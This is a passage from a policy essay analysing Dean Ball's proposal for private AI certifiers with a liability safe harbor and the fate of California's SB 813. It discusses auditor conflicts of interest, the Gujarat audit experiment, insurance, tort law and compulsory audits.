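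The bill digests on CalMatters show that the presumption of reasonable care in the amended bill had the same timing. Revocation could therefore expose a developer to future lawsuits but would not reopen the case that led to the revocation.

Ball does not settle the point in either text. In his example, he sets aside any liability Ganthropic might face for the stolen data. The victims might be able to sue despite his safe harbor, because it excludes deceitful and grossly negligent conduct, and a secret deal to ignore a known flaw could be either.

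In his replies to readers, Ball suggested that lawmakers could make a developer retroactively liable for a harm bad enough to trigger revocation. If the harm caused $1 billion in damage, the developer in the original calculation would stand to lose $1.3 billion instead of $300 million, and leniency would no longer be profitable. But Ball doubted that liability on this scale would change behavior much, because a catastrophe would bankrupt most developers and he thought companies tended to ignore risks they could not survive. His doubt applies equally to revocation, since a company cannot lose more than it has under either penalty.

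### Competing above a minimum

Hadfield and Clark propose to prevent a race to the bottom by having government set the required outcome before it licenses any regulators. Companies could still switch regulators to save money, but regulators would compete to meet the target at the lowest cost. When the investment and philanthropy group Omidyar Network supported SB 813 in 2026, it similarly wrote that the state would set outcomes and accredited experts would verify them.

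This answer is weaker for Ball's plan, which has no outcome targets at the start, and it is hard to apply to rare disasters under any plan. If a lenient certifier's only customer had a 5% chance each year of causing a major harm, the certifier would still have an 86% chance of completing a three-year designation without one. Its record would then look the same as a strict certifier's, so government would have to examine its work directly. The draft federal bill that preceded the FRONTIER Act proposed doing this by having a public center review audit results.

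### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when companies hire their own auditors comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues, 2013). Polluting plants there already had to submit yearly audits, and each plant chose and paid its auditor. The researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator to randomly place about half of 473 plants under new rules.

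For those plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers later repeated the auditors' measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% actually did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. In response, the plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

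These results strongly support the claim that auditors skew their findings in favor of the companies that hire them. They do not show that payment alone was responsible, because the researchers changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once. The remedy may also be harder to copy for AI, because evaluators have few agreed measures of whether a model is safe enough, while an engineer can measure the same chimney again and compare the two numbers.

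### Rules on staff and fees

Ball acknowledged that certifiers would need people from the AI industry, some of whom would still have a financial stake in it. His paper suggested making them sell their stakes, barring people who recently worked in the industry from certifiers' boards, and capping the share of staff with industry experience. Selling may not be simple, because employees of AI companies usually have to wait before they can cash out their shares, as Tech Policy Press points out.

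Conflict-of-interest rules also don't cover what an evaluator hopes to gain. Bak-Coleman found that the AI Evaluator Forum's standard did not cover pending job offers and could not stop a company from using future access to its models as leverage. An evaluator with no shares in a developer might still judge it leniently to get hired or invited back.

The final SB 813 lets an IVO accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses but bars terms that make any payment depend on the results, according to the text on GovBuddy. This rules out a bonus for a favorable report, but it does not stop a company from hiring someone else after an unfavorable one, so an IVO that wants repeat business still has a reason to be lenient.

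The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, also opposes payment that depends on findings, and says that evaluators working inside AI companies should have no other significant business with them. The California law requires the state to consider whether an IVO keeps financial relationships from affecting its judgment, but does not ban other business outright.

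Developers have less to gain from a lenient IVO now that the liability shield is gone, though a court may still treat an audit as relevant evidence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warned in September 2026 that badly designed assessments could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

Pooled funding would go further than a rule on fees. In 2026, Anthropic, which would itself be evaluated, proposed government or pooled funding so that evaluators would not depend financially on any one developer. But a pool would not be enough if each developer still decided which certifier received the money. The Gujarat researchers also took away the plants' choice of auditor. Doing the same for AI would remove the choice that Ball, like Hadfield and Clark, relied on to encourage better methods. Certifiers could still compete for assignments from the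 licensing body, which could favor those whose findings held up best when others repeated their tests.

### Bonds and insurance

Another way to discourage leniency is to make certifiers post a bond, which they would forfeit for negligence. Taking the bond would hurt only the negligent certifier, so a state might be more willing to do that than to strip several developers of protection. The money could also help compensate victims. But if a certifier earned an extra $5 million a year by being lenient, and its yearly chance of being caught after a major harm was 2.5%, the bond would have to exceed $200 million to make leniency unprofitable. Few of the small nonprofits that Ball hoped would enter the market could raise that much.

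LawAI proposes mandatory liability insurance instead of certification by bodies that developers hire. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk loses its own money when something goes wrong. In a separate post, LawAI notes that car insurers already have safety training programs and monitor how customers drive, because fewer accidents mean fewer claims. Insurers do compete for customers and could underprice a policy to win one, but they would bear the loss themselves.

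Ball agreed that insurance, or something like it, would probably be the best system eventually, but he thought insurers would stay out of the market until they had much more data from AI in use. "You cannot will a market into existence," he told a reader. The history of insurance against cyberattacks supports him. According to another LawAI post, insurers found it hard to help customers reduce their risk because they lacked data on how often attacks happened and how much they cost.

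Certifiers might help fill that gap. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommends that governments license IVOs so that insurers can judge AI risks better. It also proposes a federal backstop for catastrophic losses too large for private insurers. If insurers relied on certificates to set prices, developers would have a reason to prefer a certifier that insurers trusted.

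Insurance fits poorly with a full liability shield, however, because a developer that victims cannot sue has little liability to insure, and its insurer has little reason to press for safer models. Insurance could work alongside Ball's weaker variants, such as the one that would protect developers only from claims below $500 million. Under his full safe harbor, insurers would have a stake mainly in the claims he left open, including those for gross negligence and for a developer's own use of its models.

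## Whether certification should limit lawsuits

A company accused of negligence can already defend itself by showing that it followed good safety standards. The Consumer Attorneys of California used this point to oppose the March 2025 version of SB 813. If a certifier's standards were meaningful, they argued, a developer could tell the court it had met its duty of care by following them. If the standards were inadequate, injured people "should not be stripped of their rights" by an affirmative defense. A shield would therefore change the result only when the certifier had done its job badly. The argument also applies to Ball's proposals, except where a developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

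The argument that a shield matters only when the standards are poor assumes that courts usually reach the right answer. If juries sometimes blame careful developers, a shield also matters when the standards are good, because it protects those developers from mistaken verdicts and the cost of a trial. Ball expects courts to make such mistakes about AI. The consumer attorneys, who earn their living from lawsuits, trust courts to judge these cases.

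### What developers would do once certified

Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee worried that the shield would weaken companies' incentive to prevent harm. The threat of a lawsuit gives a company a financial reason to keep testing a product after release. Under the March bill, the staff wrote, a certified developer would have little reason to do more than its certifier required and would take a "check-the-box" approach to safety.

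The March bill would have protected businesses that used a certified model, except in cases of intentional misconduct. This would have given them a reason to avoid learning about the model's dangers, since finding a fault might have created evidence against them. Ball's plan protects only developers, and a court might well call a developer reckless if it deliberately ignored an obvious danger. But the plan still gives developers little legal reason to look harder for possible misuse than their certifier asks.

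Standards can also miss risks. One Hyperdimensional reader wanted developers to keep some liability for bad outcomes so that they would "think more creatively about possible risks". Another called liability one of the best protections against dangers that technical standards cannot address, such as "unknown unknowns".

Negligence law covers only part of that gap, because a defendant is normally liable only for harm it should reasonably have foreseen. If a certifier overlooks a danger that a careful developer would notice, the threat of a lawsuit gives the developer a reason to fix it. If nobody could have foreseen the danger, the developer would usually win the lawsuit. Only strict liability, which applies however careful the defendant was, would make developers pay for such harm. The objection is therefore strong for foreseeable risks that standards don't yet cover, and weaker for unforeseeable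 ones.

### Ball's case against lawsuits over misuse

Ball compares AI to other technologies that the whole economy depends on. People defrauded over the telephone cannot sue the phone company, and nobody sues a power company because a criminal used electricity. The power company can still be liable if its badly maintained lines start a fire. Ball likewise wants AI developers to be liable for their own accidents but not for their customers' misuse. Otherwise, he argues, developers could end up paying for the harms of "civilization itself".

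Ball doubts that limiting liability to foreseeable harms, as is usual, would protect AI developers, because it is hard to name a misuse of human-level intelligence that its developer could not have foreseen. He imagines a world of apes in which someone discovers a spring whose water gives drinkers human intelligence, and starts selling the water. If the seller were liable for everything the drinkers later did, Ball writes, there would not be a "cognition industry for very long".

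The comparison with telephones is imperfect because a chatbot can write a fraudster's messages, which a telephone only carries, and its developer can train it to refuse. Ball lists monitoring for illicit requests among the tasks for which only developers can take primary responsibility. He also notes that many of these older industries are among the most heavily regulated in America. Those regulations are mandatory, while AI developers could decline certification. Ball's plan does require developers to accept a certifier's rules before they get protection, but the comparison works only if those rules are about as demanding as utility regulation.

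Ball also has practical objections to lawsuits. Judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI would write the first standards, and what those standards covered would depend on which accidents reached court. Most tort cases are dismissed or settled, so few set precedents, and those that go to trial can result in very different awards for similar harms. He also fears that a single bad ruling could set American developers back by months in their competition with China.

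Victims also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built with models from Alibaba and Anthropic. He thought that if a business used Manus in a way that hurt someone, Anthropic would be by far the easiest target, however small its part in the harm. He also thought courts might in effect hold developers of open-weight models liable no matter how careful they were, because a company that keeps its model private can always apply stronger safeguards.

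Ball had a historical precedent for these predictions about AI. American courts greatly expanded liability for dangerous products in the 1960s. By the 1980s, makers of vaccines, airplanes and sports equipment were struggling to afford insurance, and some could not get it. Many states then capped certain damages and raised their standards for scientific evidence, and Ball thinks the system became more predictable. Some states also gave companies a defense if they had complied with federal standards. That is a precedent for tying protection to compliance, though public regulators set those standards.

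The Hyperdimensional reader who worked in mortgage finance cited another precedent, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which protects lenders from many legal claims if a loan meets requirements on documentation, fees and the borrower's debt relative to income. Checking those requirements is much easier than judging whether an AI developer has taken enough care.

Ball doubts that companies prepare for losses they could not survive. He compared AI developers to the chipmaker TSMC, which by his account sees little point in planning for an invasion of Taiwan. If he is right, preventing catastrophes requires other safeguards in addition to liability. But that does not mean removing liability would make developers more careful, and the argument does not apply to companies that could afford to pay the damages.

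### How much money reaches victims

Ball writes that victims receive only about 50% of the compensation awarded in tort cases, with the rest going to lawyers and other costs. He contrasts this with the federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which he says delivers an estimated 85% to victims. He takes the first figure from a 2003 Congressional Budget Office primer and gives no source for the second.

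Even if both figures are right, they support a compensation fund rather than a safe harbor. The vaccine program pays injured people through an administrative process, and neither Ball nor SB 813 proposed an equivalent. If developers paid out $100 million, victims would receive about $50 million through the courts or $85 million through a program as efficient as the one for vaccines. Under the safe harbor, developers would pay victims nothing for the harms it covers.

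### The critics' examples

The bill's critics based their examples on the March text. Most of them come out differently under Ball's paper.

| Example | March 2025 bill | Ball's paper |
|---|---|---|
| A company ignores faults in certified self-driving software, and a car kills a pedestrian | The family can sue neither the company nor the developer | The family can sue, because existing law would still govern self-driving cars |
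| A certified companion chatbot encourages a user to commit suicide | The family loses its claim unless the misconduct was intentional | The family can probably sue a developer that runs the chatbot itself |
| An armed AI drone accidentally shoots down a passenger airplane | The developer is protected | The victims' families can sue, because the plan excludes drones |
| A fraudster uses a chatbot to write emails in a bank's name | The result depends on whether stolen money counts as property damage | The victims cannot sue the developer for ordinary negligence |

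The chatbot example is the least clear. The Senate committee's staff warned that certification would block lawsuits under SB 243, a companion chatbot bill that became law later in 2025. Ball's plan would allow those lawsuits because it preserves claims under statutes. It would probably allow a negligence claim too, since a distressed person who confides in a chatbot is not misusing it. But if another company carelessly built the chatbot on the developer's model, the developer might argue that this company misused the model. Ball's paper does not define misuse precisely enough to settle whether that argument would succeed.

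A Hyperdimensional reader asked about a certified startup whose agent was supposed to give elderly people financial advice but scammed them out of millions of dollars. Ball answered that the result would depend mainly on whether the startup ran the agent itself or sold it to other firms. He added that such an egregious failure would probably indicate malfeasance by the developer, which could then lose the safe harbor. However, a fairly ordinary mistake by a developer can also cause enormous harm, and a victim would then struggle to prove gross negligence.

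The bank fraud example still applies under all of the paper's limits, because the safe harbor covers misuse by customers. If the developer was careless but not grossly so, the victims would bear any loss they could not recover from the fraudster. This criticism is narrower than the one about armed drones, but it applies to the central purpose of Ball's plan.

Ball accepts that developers must bear a meaningful part of the cost of AI misuse. He writes that leaving law enforcement, and therefore taxpayers, to deal with all of it would be "fundamentally unjust". Under his plan, developers would pay for safeguards, which might prevent some frauds but would not compensate victims of the frauds that still occur.

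### Weaker forms of protection

One of Ball's alternatives would limit the safe harbor to harms below a threshold such as $500 million in property damage. Ball acknowledged that this would be difficult because courts normally work out damages during a lawsuit, but here someone would have to estimate them before anyone knew whether the lawsuit could go ahead. He suggested having a neutral third party make the estimate.

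The threshold would also exclude some very large losses. If a fraud took $1,000 from each of 400,000 people, they would lose $400 million in total, but none of them could sue the developer for ordinary negligence. The threshold fits poorly with Ball's view of deterrence, because it would keep liability for the disasters he thinks companies ignore and remove it for a $50 million loss that a company could pay and would want to avoid. It makes more sense as a way to compensate victims of disasters, though a bankrupt developer could pay only part of what it owed.

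Ball's other alternative was a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. The May 1, 2025 version of California's SB 813 included this presumption. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's analysis, a victim could overcome it with "admissible evidence the court finds contrary" to the presumption.

Read literally, that wording would have given developers little protection. Victims in negligence cases already have to prove that the defendant was careless, so they would introduce such evidence anyway. A presumption of reasonable care would also not help against a strict liability claim, where the developer's care is irrelevant. A court might have read the clause more favorably to developers and demanded especially persuasive evidence. Unless courts did so, McNerney's wording met most of the consumer attorneys' objection, but only by removing most of the shield's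 benefit to developers.

### Leicht's objection that lawsuits must stay frightening

Leicht objected that Ball's plan depends on the liability system Ball criticizes. If developers seek certification mainly to avoid lawsuits, the plan works only while lawsuits remain a serious threat. Legislators would then have a reason to leave bad liability law in place, because making it fairer would weaken the incentive to join. Companies working on the next new technology would face the same law without a certification scheme to protect them. Ball had said he rejected the "casino" of seemingly random liability, and Leicht replied that the plan would prevent that system from ever changing.

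The history Ball recounts gives Leicht's argument some support. States reformed their tort systems after the insurance crisis of the 1980s, which suggests that pressure from affected industries can improve the law. If certification limited lawsuits against AI developers, they might stop pressing for reforms that would help everyone else.

Leicht also questioned how voluntary the plan would be. Ball presents the choice between certification and ordinary liability as a market test. But if ordinary liability is as intolerable as he claims, developers have no real alternative to certification, and certifiers face little competition from outside the system. Leicht feared that a few certifiers could then dominate the market.

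He was responding to Ball's newsletter post, which proposed protection from all tort liability. His objection is weaker against the paper, because developers would still face lawsuits over their own accidents and would still benefit from better liability law. It is also weaker against California's rebuttable presumption, which offered much less protection.

### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

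According to LegiScan, the Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill on May 23, 2025, stopping it for the rest of the year. The committee's staff had warned that the presumption could increase court costs by encouraging new lawsuits and making trials more complex. They estimated that a court day costs about $10,500, but did not explain why a rule that favored developers would encourage people to sue them.

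McNerney removed the presumption on January 5, 2026, in the same amendment that introduced IVOs and the state commission. In the text on CalMatters, IVOs would still have certified AI models, but the certificate no longer had any stated effect in a lawsuit. The official digest in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 813* (2026) mentions no liability protection either. The Senate floor analysis later that month repeated the old estimate of court costs, which can give the impression that the presumption survived. It also quoted TechNet's complaint that the bill "lacks clear incentives", which was fair because the amendment had removed the main incentive.

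The June 2026 version had no shield from lawsuits either. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, McNerney agreed to amend the bill for a July 1 hearing to address how courts should treat audits. In the final law, as reproduced by GovBuddy, an audit of a system under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm from AI. Failure to meet a standard does not by itself create liability.

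This is close to what the consumer attorneys said courts could already do. The clause does not specify how much weight an audit should carry, or whether its findings must be favorable. A developer might cite an audit to show it took care, while a victim might cite the same audit to show the developer knew about a danger.

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association, opposed the final version partly because of this clause. It argued that the "identified standards" were undefined and that voluntary audits could become expected in practice. That could happen if victims' lawyers began asking why a developer had skipped an audit that its competitors paid for. But the law does not treat the lack of an audit as proof of carelessness.

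The Consumer Attorneys of California were still listed as opponents in January 2026, after the shield had been removed. Neither they nor the three advocacy groups that had also opposed the shield were on the Assembly committee's list in July or the Senate's final list on August 30, which named only BSA. This suggests that the shield had been their main objection, but none of the legislative analyses records a formal withdrawal, and an undated CalMatters table still lists all four groups as opponents.

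The Institute for Law and AI's essay on developers hiring their own referees describes SB 813 as a failed bill. The liability shield did fail, but the bill became law.

### Making audits compulsory

Without a shield from lawsuits, developers need another reason to pay a certifier. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff suggested in April 2025 that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough. Fathom later argued similarly that verified companies would gain a market advantage. Ball's paper also says that a certificate's effect on a developer's reputation could be far more valuable than the threat of an ordinary government fine. If that is right, the shield may never have been necessary. Anthropic supported the final bill, which had no shield, though supporting a voluntary system does not commit a company to using it.

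TechNet warned that developers could face conflicting sets of best practices from different states, pointing to Ohio's HB 628, which also proposes IVOs, and a Connecticut pilot under SB 5. Liability protection would add to the problem, because a certificate might protect a developer in one state's courts but not in another's. Ball preferred a federal law partly for this reason.

Congress could also make audits compulsory. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the Assembly committee's summary, large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year to check their compliance and assess how well they manage risks. They would have to give the IVO unredacted records and access to staff. A federal center would license the IVOs, review their findings and refer possible violations to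 the Attorney General. The FRONTIER Act, introduced the following month, has a similar requirement.

Compulsory audits avoid Leicht's objection because developers would have to take part however fair liability law was. They also avoid the consumer attorneys' objection if passing an audit does not block a victim's lawsuit. Anthropic called for compulsory independent evaluation in June 2026, and both it and OpenAI publicly supported the Illinois bill requiring yearly audits, so at least some leading developers were willing to accept legally required outside checks.
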